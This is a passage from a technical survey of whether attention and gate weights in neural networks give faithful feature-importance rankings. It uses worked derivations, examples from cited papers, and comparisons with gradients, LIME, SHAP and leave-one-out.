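*Borrowing From the Future* (Sun, Engelhard and Goldstein, 2025) goes further and gives every coordinate of every vector its own weight. Its model predicts autism and recurrent ear infections from medical codes recorded before birth, at birth and during early childhood. For each coordinate, a softmax divides a total weight of 1 among these time windows. Because every coordinate receives the same total, the weights can rank the windows for a given coordinate but not the coordinates themselves. The weights are also uninformative for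 predictions made before birth. The model masks out the later windows, so the prenatal window gets a weight of exactly 1 on every coordinate, however weakly its codes predict the outcome.

A different design uses a small set of learned vectors, called latent tokens, as queries that attend to the inputs. With *M* latent tokens and *N* inputs, each head produces an *M*-by-*N* table of attention weights, and each row ranks the inputs for one latent token. This comes closer to a feature ranking, as long as each feature has its own input token.

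That condition does not hold in the card-transaction model in *CARTA* (Chandrahas, Munoz and Bellapu, 2026), which uses eight latent tokens. All the continuous columns share one input token, and all the columns with few categories share another. Only identifiers with many values, such as the merchant's name, get their own. One of the paper's two datasets had 15 numeric columns, three categorical ones and no such identifiers, so the latent tokens had only two input tokens to attend to.

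The rows of the table also need combining. Akhare, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *High-Fidelity Industrial Crash Dynamics Prediction via Geometry-Aware Operator Learning*, use a form of attention that makes this easy. Latent tokens collect information from the points of a simulated car body and send it back to the points, without exchanging any among themselves:

$$Y = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,V$$

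$W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ holds the latent tokens' weights on the points, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ holds the points' weights on the latent tokens, and $V$ holds the value vectors. The product $W_{\mathrm{dec}}W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives each point's exact weight on every other point. Its rank is at most *M*, which limits how much the rankings can differ between points. With a single latent token, all points would share one ranking.

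*TIMEPERCEIVER* (Lee and Lee, 2025), a model for forecasting time series, also sends information from latent tokens back to the inputs. But the latent tokens first pass through several self-attention layers, so multiplying the outer two tables would leave out part of the calculation.

### Two published latent rankings

In *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships*, Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues (2025) ranked the coordinates of a bottleneck embedding. They studied a film of lead titanate, a material divided into small regions, or domains, with different directions of electric polarization. They cut a microscope map of the film into patches, mostly 9 by 9 pixels, and trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) to describe each patch by ten latent numbers and an angle. A small transformer treated these 11 numbers as tokens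 and predicted the film's electrical and mechanical properties at that spot. They measured each coordinate's importance by the average attention it received.

For the bias voltage, the top-ranked coordinates were those that varied most slowly across the film. Slautin and colleagues link these to the polarization direction of the c-domains. For two other properties, the attention weights were nearly equal. Slautin and colleagues suggest that the encoder had spread the densely packed a-domains over several coordinates, which made the attention look "blurred".

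SHAP scores for the same transformer ranked the same coordinates highest for bias voltage, and a transformer trained directly on the pixels also pointed to the c-domains. The second result is a more useful check because it doesn't depend on the encoder. SHAP scores only show how the transformer used the latent coordinates, so even perfect agreement with attention wouldn't show what those coordinates contain. The link between coordinates and domains rests largely on how each coordinate varies across the film. Changing one type of domain in the image and checking which coordinates changed would have tested this link more directly. Slautin and colleagues tested attention against a known answer, but they used raw synthetic spectra rather than latent embeddings.

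In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) examined rankings of whole latent vectors in digital pathology, where a tissue slide has many patches but only one label. In ABMIL, a standard model for this task, a pretrained network encodes each patch separately as a vector, and an attention layer pools the vectors. Because each vector comes from one patch, a pathologist can look at the top-ranked patch. They proposed a new way to train such models and used ABMIL as the baseline, so their tests also measure how well ordinary attention performs.

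On slides with marked tumors, ABMIL's attention identified tumor patches well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 93.2 out of 100. Chraki and colleagues took correctly classified examples and removed patches in order of attention. If that order reflects influence, ABMIL's confidence should fall steadily, but it did not. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) offers the explanation that the non-linear steps in such models let patches with little attention contribute substantially to the prediction.

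### Why a latent ranking is not a ranking of inputs

Suppose an encoder turns two inputs into two latent coordinates:

$$z_1 = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2 \qquad z_2 = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$$

An attention layer gives them constant weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the next layer treats both coordinates equally. The output is then:

$$0.9z_1 + 0.1z_2 = (0.09 + 0.09)\,x_1 + (0.81 + 0.01)\,x_2 = 0.18x_1 + 0.82x_2$$

The first coordinate has nine times the weight of the second, but it mostly encodes the second input. Treating "latent 1" as "feature 1" would therefore reverse the ranking. The traced shares, 0.18 and 0.82, are also less uneven than the weights.

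Even this calculation relies on the two simplifying conditions. If the next layer multiplied $z_2$ by 20, the inputs would contribute $1.89x_1$ and $1.01x_2$, and $x_1$ would rank first even though the attention weights had not changed. If the weights varied with the inputs, as they do in most attention layers, an input could also affect the output by changing the weights.

Trained encoders can mix their inputs much more thoroughly. *Similarity-Based Bike Station Expansion via Hybrid Denoising Autoencoders* (2026) compresses data about city locations, such as the distance to the nearest transit stop and the number of bike lanes, into eight latent coordinates. In a SHAP analysis, no single feature dominated any coordinate. The coordinates had low correlations with one another, but coordinates can be uncorrelated and still depend on the same features. For example, if two inputs are independent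 and have the same variance, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, even though each depends equally on both inputs.

Xia, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy and interpretable stacking via TabNet-driven feature generation for breast cancer diagnosis*, seem to have mistakenly matched the coordinates of a TabNet embedding to features by position. They measure how much each coordinate varies across patients, turn the variances into weights, and multiply each column of the table by the weight in the same position. They argue that irrelevant features should have low variance because TabNet suppresses them. But the embedding comes out of fully connected layers that mix the columns, so its fifth coordinate has no particular connection to the fifth column.

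They then fit LightGBM, a decision-tree model, to the weighted columns. Well-known signs of malignancy rank high in its SHAP scores, which Xia and colleagues take as evidence that TabNet's attention works. But a decision tree splits a column at a threshold, and multiplying the column by a positive number only moves the threshold. LightGBM would probably have ranked the columns much the same with any other positive weights.

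### Why the coordinates may be arbitrary

Even a correct account of what each coordinate contains may describe an accident of training. Suppose that a linear layer with matrix $W$ follows the embedding $z$, and let $R$ be any invertible matrix of the right size. Then:

$$Wz = (WR^{-1})(Rz)$$

An encoder that produces $Rz$, followed by a layer with matrix $WR^{-1}$, gives the same output for every input as an encoder that produces $z$, followed by a layer with matrix $W$. If the training objective depends only on the outputs, it has the same value for both versions.

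Take the two coordinates above and suppose the next layer computes $3z_1 + z_2$. A second encoder could produce the sum and the difference instead:

$$u_1 = z_1 + z_2 = x_1 + x_2 \qquad u_2 = z_1 - z_2 = 0.8x_2 - 0.8x_1$$

The next layer would compute $2u_1 + u_2$. Both models reduce to $1.2x_1 + 2.8x_2$, so they can't be distinguished by their predictions. But each coordinate depends mostly on one input in the first model and equally strongly on both inputs in the second.

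If we freeze either encoder and train a gate on its coordinates, the gate can rank "mostly $x_2$" against "mostly $x_1$" with the first encoder, but only the sum against the difference with the second. The top-ranked coordinate from one encoder therefore has no counterpart in the other. The same problem could arise with the 16-number embedding of Chandrahas and colleagues, which they freeze and reuse for later tasks. A gate with one weight per coordinate can't undo such a change of coordinates, whereas their linear probe, a logistic regression on the frozen embedding, can, apart from the effect of any penalty on its coefficients.

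Some models allow less freedom. If a non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately right after the embedding, arbitrary mixing will usually change the outputs, although reordering the coordinates still won't. Training the encoder together with the gate, or penalizing certain kinds of embedding, can also favor some coordinates over others. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) deliberately orders the latents. Its training objective sums the reconstruction errors from using only the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on, which pushes the latents most useful for reconstructing the input to the front. But a prediction might depend on a detail that hardly affects reconstruction.

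Retraining can change what each coordinate represents, even when the data and design stay nearly the same. In one fold (a training and test split) of the breast cancer study, the coordinate "TabNet_Embed_12" had the third-highest SHAP score in one of the tree models. Xia and colleagues retrained TabNet for each inner fold, so coordinate 12 may represent something else in another fold. Averaging its importance over folds could therefore combine scores for different learned features.

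### Tracing a ranking back to the inputs

One way to get from latents to inputs is to compute gradients through the encoder. For an output $y$, the chain rule gives:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The first factor has to include any effect of $z_k$ on the attention weights. In the worked example, the result is 0.18 for $x_1$ and 0.82 for $x_2$. These values stay the same under any change of coordinates $R$ because the whole model still computes the same function.

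This calculation goes straight from the output to the inputs, so the latent ranking is unnecessary. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model that processes each slice of a breast MRI scan and then combines the slices. Two attention-based methods produced maps only within slices, so the study had to weight each map by the attention its slice received. The gradient methods didn't need this step because they started from the final prediction.

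Gradients take little compute, about one backward pass per output, but they require access to the encoder's internals and only describe small changes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares gradient-based attributions with the measured effects of changing individual latents in language models. The attributions nearly always identified the latent with the largest effect when the changes were small, but were less reliable when the changes were very large. Integrated gradients cover larger changes but are slower. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) advises researchers who use them to report the baseline and number of steps, and to check the results across different stains and scanners.

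The lipreading study used integrated gradients to measure how features within each data source affected predictions. This revealed conflicts between sources that a single weight for each source could not have shown. Pupil diameter pushed predictions towards "strong lipreader" in the viewing summary but towards "weak lipreader" in the gaze sequence. Distance from the lips had the opposite pattern.

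Correlation takes even less computation. *LaCoGSEA* (2026) correlates each gene's activity with each latent coordinate across a set of samples, which gives a signed ranking of genes for every coordinate without any gradients. However, a gene the encoder ignores can still rank high if its activity rises and falls with that of a gene the encoder uses.

Ablating an input measures its effect through every path in the model, provided that the whole model runs again, including the encoder and the attention layer. However, it can create unrealistic inputs, and it requires at least one extra run per input, or more if the analyst tests combinations. Removing whole data sources takes fewer runs. *Predicting Individual Differences in Lipreading From Eye-Tracking and Pupillometry* reports that accuracy fell from 0.680 to 0.618 without the viewing summary, to 0.656 without the gaze sequence and to 0.665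 without the map of where people looked. These differences are uncertain because the classification used only 18 participants. Replacing the learned weights with a plain average gave an accuracy of 0.658, so the weights may not matter much to the predictions.

The remaining option is to encode each feature, patch or source separately, as ABMIL does, which avoids the problem. Each weight then refers to a known part of the input, although it still cannot rank the details within that part. However, the encoder cannot combine information from different parts before the attention layer weighs them. Chraki and colleagues included a synthetic task in which the label depends on whether a set of handwritten digits contains certain consecutive pairs. ABMIL scored 85.7 (area under the ROC curve, out of 100), while TransMIL, which combines information across images before pooling, scored 94.6.

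Some of that gap probably came from training, since the new method of Chraki and colleagues also encodes the images separately and reached 94.1. Mixing also had a drawback on the tumor slides, where TransMIL classified slightly better than ABMIL but its attention scored only 28.2 at picking out tumor patches.

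## The mathematics of what an attention weight leaves out

Even when each attention weight refers to a known input, the weight alone does not determine how much that input matters. A single layer is enough to see why. Suppose an attention layer pools *n* inputs into one number:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i s_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention weight on input *i*, and $s_i$ is the contribution that the input's value vector would make to the output if $a_i$ were 1. If a linear layer with weights $w$ follows the attention layer, $s_i$ is the dot product of $w$ and the value vector. Some current models have a similar last step. For example, LimiX-2M, the tabular model of Wang and colleagues, uses attention to pool all the feature tokens into one vector, then predicts from that vector.

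### Removing one input

Suppose we delete input *i* and leave the scores of the other inputs as they were. The softmax now divides by a smaller total, so every remaining weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-a_i)$. The new output and the effect of the removal are:

$$y_{-i} = \frac{y - a_i s_i}{1-a_i} \qquad\qquad y - y_{-i} = \frac{a_i\,(s_i - y)}{1-a_i}$$

Take three inputs with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and contributions of 1, 4 and −3. The output is 1.2.

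| Input | Attention weight | Contribution | Weight × contribution | Output without the input | Effect of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.67 | −0.47 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 | 1.67 | −0.47 |

Input 2 matters most, and inputs 1 and 3 matter equally, although input 1 has seven times the weight of input 3. Multiplying each weight by its contribution does not solve the problem. Input 1 adds 0.7 to the sum, yet removing it raises the output to 1.67, the average of the other two inputs.

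The effect also equals $a_i(s_i - y_{-i})$, the attention weight times the gap between the input's contribution and the weighted average of the other contributions. Removing an input with a large weight can therefore have little effect if its contribution is close to that average.

Engineers have derived the same formula to save memory. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and deleting some of them frees space. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, use a vector version of the formula to choose which tokens to delete. They conclude that attention alone is insufficient, because a token matters only if it gets a noticeable weight and its value vector differs from the layer's current output. *CAOTE* (2025) likewise finds that the best token to delete can change once the score includes the value vectors. When attention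 is perfectly even, the effect of deleting a token reduces to $(s_i - y)/(n-1)$, which depends on the values alone. *ValueDiff* (2026) starts from this case.

A small weight is more informative than a large one. *ForesightKV* (2026) proves that if no value vector is longer than some limit *C*, deleting tokens changes the layer's output by at most $2C$ times the attention they received. For a single input, this follows from the gap formula, since a contribution and an average of contributions can be at most $2C$ apart. In the example, *C* is 4, so input 3 could have had an effect of at most 0.8. No similar lower bound applies to input 1, so its effect could have been zero. The upper bound covers only an input's effect through its own value vector in this layer, and an input can also affect the prediction in other ways.

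Effects of single removals do not add up either. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the formula for removing a whole set *J* of inputs, which in the notation used here is:

$$y - y_{-J} = \frac{\sum_{i \in J} a_i\,(s_i - y)}{1-\sum_{i \in J} a_i}$$

Removing inputs 1 and 3 together leaves only input 2, so the output rises from 1.2 to 4. This effect of −2.8 is three times the sum of the two separate effects. Finding the set of a given size whose removal does the least damage is NP-hard, so an exact search is impractical for long texts. Zhang and colleagues therefore score tokens one at a time. They checked this shortcut by brute force on small sets of lightly weighted tokens, where the median damage was at most 1.16 times the minimum in each of three language models. Scoring tokens individually may work well for choosing which to discard but fail for the few heavily weighted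 inputs that an analyst usually wants to explain.

### Changing one input slightly

The gradient describes a small change instead of a removal. Let $e_i$ be the score that the softmax turns into $a_i$, and suppose for now that it depends only on input *i*. Raising $e_i$ slightly increases $a_i$ at the rate $a_i(1-a_i)$ and reduces every other weight $a_j$ at the rate $a_i a_j$. Together these shifts change the output at the rate $a_i(s_i - y)$. The input also changes its own contribution, so the full gradient is:

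$$\frac{dy}{dx_i} = a_i\frac{ds_i}{dx_i} + a_i\,(s_i - y)\frac{de_i}{dx_i}$$

The value term, on the left, holds the attention weights fixed. The weight term, on the right, accounts for how the input shifts attention towards or away from itself. The two terms can cancel. Suppose raising input 1 in the example increases its contribution at a rate of 1 and its score at a rate of 5. The value term is 0.7 and the weight term is 0.7 × (−0.2) × 5, or −0.7. The gradient is zero even though input 1 has the largest weight, because the gain in its own contribution offsets the loss from taking attention away from inputs that contribute more on average.

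Jain and Wallace computed the gradient with the attention weights held fixed, which leaves only the value term. If every input changed its contribution at the same rate, this gradient would rank the inputs exactly as attention does. Attention is therefore more likely to agree with this gradient than with one computed from the complete formula.

In self-attention, a score often depends on several inputs, because the query and the keys already contain information from elsewhere. The weight term then becomes a sum over all the scores that the input can alter:

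$$\sum_{j} a_j\,(s_j - y)\frac{\partial e_j}{\partial x_i}$$

An input that receives almost no attention can have a large gradient if changing it shifts the attention that other inputs receive. The switch variable $x_5$ in the example by Amekoe and colleagues worked this way.

An attention weight therefore doesn't show the size of a feature's contribution, its sign, or the feature's effect on the weights themselves. The sign alone can matter a great deal to a doctor or a loan applicant, and *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) holds that a faithful explanation must get it right. *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) analyzes each word using separate scores for polarity and attention.

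### Gates and the layers after them

The gates that multiply each column of a table by its weight have a similar problem, and here the arithmetic is even simpler. Suppose a gate gives two columns weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the next layer multiplies the results by 0.1 and 4. If both inputs are 1, their contributions are:

$$0.8 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.08 \qquad\qquad 0.2 \times 4 \times 1 = 0.8$$

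The column with a quarter of the attention contributes ten times as much to the output as the other column. If the gate stays fixed, setting either input to zero changes the output by exactly that input's contribution.

A second model could use gate weights of 0.2 and 0.8, followed by weights of 0.4 and 1. If both gates are constant, the two models make the same prediction for every row, because 0.2 × 0.4 is also 0.08 and 0.8 × 1 is also 0.8, but their attention weights rank the features in opposite order. The same could happen in the network of Škrlj and colleagues, whose attention layer feeds into two dense layers.

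### Gradients and LIME for the same model

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) worked out what several explanation methods give for the same text classifier. The classifier has a single attention layer with several heads. Each head uses the summary token's query to pool the value vectors, and a linear layer turns each pooled vector into a number. The average of these numbers across heads determines whether a review is classified as positive or negative. The classifier has no skip connections (which would add a layer's input to its output) and no further non-linear steps.

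Their first theorem gives the exact gradient with respect to each token's embedding. For every head it has the same two terms as the formula above. With a single head, it simplifies to:

$$\nabla_i\, y = a_i\,\bigl[\,u + (s_i - y)\,r\,\bigr]$$

The vectors $u$ and $r$ come from the model's matrices and the summary token's query, so they are the same for every token. The gradients for two tokens can therefore differ only because of the tokens' attention weights and how far their contributions lie from the average. If all contributions are close to the average, the length of the gradient is proportional to the attention weight. A correlation between attention and gradients is thus partly built into a model like this one. Lopardo and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and warn that it may not hold for deeper models.

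The second theorem concerns LIME. For text, LIME replaces random sets of words with a placeholder for unknown words, records the model's outputs, and fits a weighted linear regression with one coefficient per word. Lopardo and colleagues derive an approximation to these coefficients. For one head, apart from a constant factor that does not affect the ranking, it is:

$$\beta_i \;\propto\; a_i s_i - a_h s_h$$

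Here $a_h$ and $s_h$ are the attention weight and contribution of the placeholder in the same position. The theorem assumes that LIME draws many samples and uses a weak regression penalty and a wide neighbourhood. It also assumes that all words in the text are distinct, that the text is long but much shorter than the model's input window, and that value vectors and token scores are bounded. Because the scores are bounded, no single word can dominate attention in a long window, so the result does not cover heads that put most of their weight on one word.

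The expression may also be incomplete. Swapping one word for the placeholder slightly changes the softmax total, and a direct first-order calculation gives the effect as $a_i(s_i - y) - a_h(s_h - y)$. This matches the theorem only if the output is near zero or the word and the placeholder get similar weights. Even so, Lopardo and colleagues found that the theorem's expression matched LIME's actual output very well, including on a 99-token review with repeated words.

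Both theorems include the final linear layer, which attention weights do not take into account. If that layer cancels a token's value vector, so that $s_i = 0$, the token's attention weight does not affect its direct contribution, however large the weight is. Both methods can also return negative scores. In an example sentence from the paper, every method marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and the product of gradient and input marked it as negative. Only the attention scores ranked "popular" first.

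Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than attention weights. This seems right for their model, since it uses the contributions to compute its output. But the choice of placeholder can affect LIME's ranking, because a word gets a score near zero whenever its weighted contribution matches the placeholder's.

### Why transformers are not additive

Many attribution methods give each feature one score, and readers naturally take the scores as amounts that add up. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a transformer cannot work like this on texts of varying length. An additive model starts from a constant *b* and adds one number for each token, which may depend on the token's position:

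$$F(t_1,\dots,t_k) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(t_i)$$

The proof uses a text that repeats one word, such as "perfect" written *k* times. Every copy has the same key and value vectors, so each gets an attention weight of $1/k$, and the weighted average of the value vectors is that same value vector. The later layers receive the same numbers whether the word appears once or twenty times, so the output cannot change. An additive model would add another $w_i$ for every copy. The argument extends to several heads and, by induction, to several layers.

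The theorem has four assumptions:

- The model accepts texts of every length from one token up to some maximum of at least two.
- It has no positional codes, so it cannot tell where in the text a token stands.
- The summary token, if there is one, counts as an ordinary token.
- The additive model gives a non-zero number to at least one token in the second position or later, which excludes constant models and models that read only the first token.

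Real language models break the second assumption. Leemann and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, because the later layers would have to undo the softmax for an enormous number of possible texts. This argument is plausible but not a proof, though their experiments on unmodified models support it. They trained BERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts made from ten words whose true effects add up. On texts that repeated "perfect", the models' outputs stayed almost constant, while ordinary fully connected networks followed the straight line expected from additive effects reasonably well.

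A four-layer BERT scored both "perfect" and "perfect perfect" at 2.5, "worst" at −2.6 and "worst worst" at −2.5. To match these outputs, an additive model must assign −2.6 to "worst" in first position and 0 to "perfect" in second position. It therefore predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", but BERT scored that input at 0.0.

A word's SHAP score therefore depends on how many other words share the credit. If the output is 2.5 for one or more copies of a word and zero for an empty text, each of *k* copies must get $2.5/k$ by symmetry. In the experiment, every "perfect" had a true effect of 1.5. SHAP overestimated this in short texts and underestimated it in long ones, for both BERT and GPT-2. Its scores still correctly divide up the output that the model produced, but a word's score need not equal the amount the output would fall if someone deleted the word, or the word's effect in the data.

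LIME is affected more directly because it fits an additive model. No choice of coefficients can reproduce the transformer's output for every set of deletions, although the fit may still be close for small changes. Attention weights have the same limitation because they also give one number per token. Leemann and colleagues therefore propose a surrogate model with two scores per token.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, also prove that attention weights cannot be Shapley values when some inputs get more attention than others. Their proof treats the total attention as the payoff to be divided, whereas a Shapley value for a prediction divides the model's output.

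The theorem on additive models does not cover a table with fixed columns, where the number of tokens never changes. A single attention layer can represent an additive model there. If all scores are constant and equal, each of the *n* columns gets a weight of $1/n$. The value vector for column *i* can carry $n\,w_i(x_i)$, so the weighted output is the sum of the $w_i(x_i)$. SHAP and LIME could describe this model well if they replaced values instead of deleting columns, but attention would rank all the columns equally, however much their effects differed.

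### Different weights with the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked whether an attention head's output determines its weights. They call the weights identifiable if only one set could have produced the output. In the three-input example they are not. Weights of 0.35, 0.4 and 0.25 also give an output of 1.2:

$$0.35 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 4 + 0.25 \times (-3) = 1.2$$

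Input 1 has dropped from first place to second. Any step in the direction (−7, 4, 3) keeps both the output and the total weight unchanged, so infinitely many other sets of weights give the same output.

A real head's output is the weighted sum of one vector per input. These vectors span at most as many dimensions as the head's value vectors have numbers. Brunner and colleagues show that if there are at least two more inputs than dimensions, the weights can be changed in some directions without changing the output or the sum of the weights. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough change keeps them positive. The value vectors in BERT's standard version have 64 numbers, and many texts have more inputs than that.

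Most tables have fewer columns than that, but their vectors can be much more alike. Wang and colleagues prove that if a model embeds every cell with the same linear layer and adds no codes to identify the columns, the embedded cells span at most two dimensions. The output of a first-layer attention head then depends on the attention weights only through the weighted average of the cells' values. With three or more columns, different weights can give the same average and therefore the same output. Adding column codes relaxes the two-dimension limit.

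Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the rest effective attention. On Wikipedia texts, effective and raw attention were identical up to 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as texts got longer. BERT's strong attention to separator tokens in its middle layers largely disappeared in effective attention. Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to one, so *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposed a version that remains a probability distribution. In the three-input example, effective attention is about (0.05, 0.18, −0.14). It ranks input 2 first, as does ranking inputs by the effect of removing them, but it gives input 3 three times the weight of input 1 in magnitude, although removing either has the same effect.

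Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof does not account for how a head computes its weights. The scores come from queries and keys of limited length, so the head may be unable to produce some of the alternative weights. They find that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues suggested, though still not always unique. They also propose shorter keys or longer value vectors, and report that text classifiers with these changes performed as well as before on ten datasets.

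Lack of identifiability is a weaker objection to attention rankings than it may seem. The program can print the weights, so an analyst does not have to recover them from the output. Two sets of weights that produce the same output can also produce different outputs once the inputs change. Removing input 1 raises the output by 0.47 with the original weights but by only 0.11 with the alternative weights. The weights therefore carry information about influence, but extracting it also requires the contributions.

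### When weights and influence agree

The effect of removing an input is its weight times its gap from the average of the rest. Attention therefore ranks inputs correctly when the gaps are about equal, when inputs with larger weights also have larger gaps, or when the weights differ by a larger factor than the gaps do. In the example, input 1 has seven times the weight of input 3, but input 3 has seven times the gap (4.67 against 0.67), so the two tie. With only two inputs, the gaps are always equal, so attention ranks them correctly by this measure.

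For small changes, attention matches the size of the gradient if every input's contribution changes at the same rate and the weight term is negligible. The weight term is small when the scores barely respond to the inputs or when all contributions are close to the average. For a gate followed by a linear layer, the columns need similar scales and the next layer's weights need to be similar in size.

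These conditions cover one head in one layer. In a full model, the heads must also have similar weights or matter equally, the later layers must not reorder the effects, and each token must still represent its own feature after the encoder mixes information across tokens. The attention weights alone do not show whether any of these conditions holds. Checking them requires the value vectors and the later layers, and an analyst who has those can calculate the effects directly.

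Correcting attention weights for the value vectors may make little difference in some uses. Bilal and colleagues tested their deletion method on long-document tasks, keeping only 128 tokens in memory. Scoring tokens with queries from a sampled continuation of the text, not just from the prompt, raised the average result from 35.87 to 39.81, and using several continuations raised it to 40.28. The removal formula, which corrects for the value vectors, brought only a minor improvement, so the choice of query mattered more.

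## Comparing attention rankings with other rankings and with human judgement

Researchers often test an attention ranking by ranking the same features with another method and measuring how well the two orders agree. A common measure, Kendall's tau, looks at every pair of features. If $C$ pairs have the same order in both rankings, $D$ pairs have opposite orders, and there are $n$ features with no ties, then:

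$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose attention ranks four columns as age, height, weight and blood pressure, and another method swaps age and height. Five of the six pairs of columns are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares each feature's position in the two lists, gives 0.8 for the same rankings. Scores from studies that use different measures are therefore not directly comparable.

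Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means that 70% of the pairs have the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% expected by chance. A swap at the bottom of the list lowers tau as much as a swap at the top, although most users only care about the top. The Jaccard index can be used to compare only the top features. It is the number of features near the top of both lists divided by the number near the top of either. The result depends on the cut-off. In the example, the overlap is 0 for the top feature and 1 for the top two.

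### Attention against gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace made this comparison for text models on 12 tasks. For each text, they ranked the words by attention, by gradient size (with the attention weights held fixed) and by leave-one-out, and calculated tau between the attention ranking and each of the other two. They then averaged tau over the test texts.

Their main model used a BiLSTM, a recurrent encoder that reads the text in both directions, so the vector at each word can contain information about every other word. For comparison, they also trained models with an "averaging" encoder, which processes each word separately before the attention layer combines the results. The table shows the mean tau for each task, with a range where the classes differ.

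| Task | Average length in tokens | Gradient, recurrent | Gradient, averaging | Leave-one-out, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Drug side effects in tweets | 20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
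| Business or world news | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions needing one fact (bAbI 1) | 8 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI 2) | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
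| Questions needing three facts (bAbI 3) | 421 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

With the recurrent encoder, attention agreed only modestly with either measure. Agreement was lowest for the posts about hockey and baseball, which the model classified very well (F1 of 0.94), so an accurate model can have attention weights that barely match its gradients. Agreement also varied a lot between individual texts. For the short film-review sentences, the standard deviation of tau was about 0.2, half the mean.

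Statistical significance is a poor guide here to how closely the rankings agree, because it depends heavily on the length of the text. Even a weak correlation can be significant in a long text, which has more words to compare. The correlation was significant for every hospital note in the anemia task but for only 58% to 59% of the film-review sentences, although the mean tau was nearly the same.

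The averaging encoder showed much higher agreement on every task. It predicted about as well as the recurrent encoder on the classification tasks but markedly worse on the question-answering tasks. The highest agreement in the table, 0.84 for bAbI 2, therefore came from a model that did not predict well.

### Why mixing by the encoder lowers agreement

Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the gap, because it mixes the words before the attention layer weighs them.

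The gradient makes this easy to see. Let $a_j$ be the attention weight at position *j* and $s_j$ the contribution of the vector there, as in the formulas for a single attention layer. With the attention weights held fixed, the gradient for word *t* is:

$$\frac{dy}{dx_t} = \sum_{j} a_j \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_t}$$

In the averaging model, word *t* affects only its own vector, so the sum has one term, proportional to $a_t$. In the recurrent model, the word also affects the output through the vectors at other positions, and each of these effects depends on the attention at that position.

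Take three words with attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If each contribution changes at a rate of 1 with its own word and does not depend on the others, the gradients are also 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Now suppose that the contribution at position 1 changes at rates of 0.3 with word 1, 0.6 with word 2 and 0.1 with word 3, while the other two positions stay as before. The gradients become:

| Word | Attention weight | Through position 1 | Through its own position | Gradient |
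|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | – | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Word 2 now ranks first and tau falls from 1 to 0.33, although the attention weights have not changed. Most of word 2's influence passes through the vector at position 1.

Part of the averaging encoder's advantage comes from holding the attention weights fixed. Leave-one-out reruns the whole model without the word, so the weights can change. Attention still agreed with leave-one-out better in the averaging model, by about 0.375 in tau on average. This is stronger evidence that mixing matters, though the two encoders also differ in other ways.

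### Whether the other rankings are a fair standard

Low agreement counts against attention only if the other ranking is a good measure of influence. Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, object that such comparisons treat a method like SHAP as the truth that attention should replicate. They add that SHAP and LIME scores can be negative while attention weights cannot. The objection about signs does not apply to Jain and Wallace, who used the size of each gradient and of each change in output.

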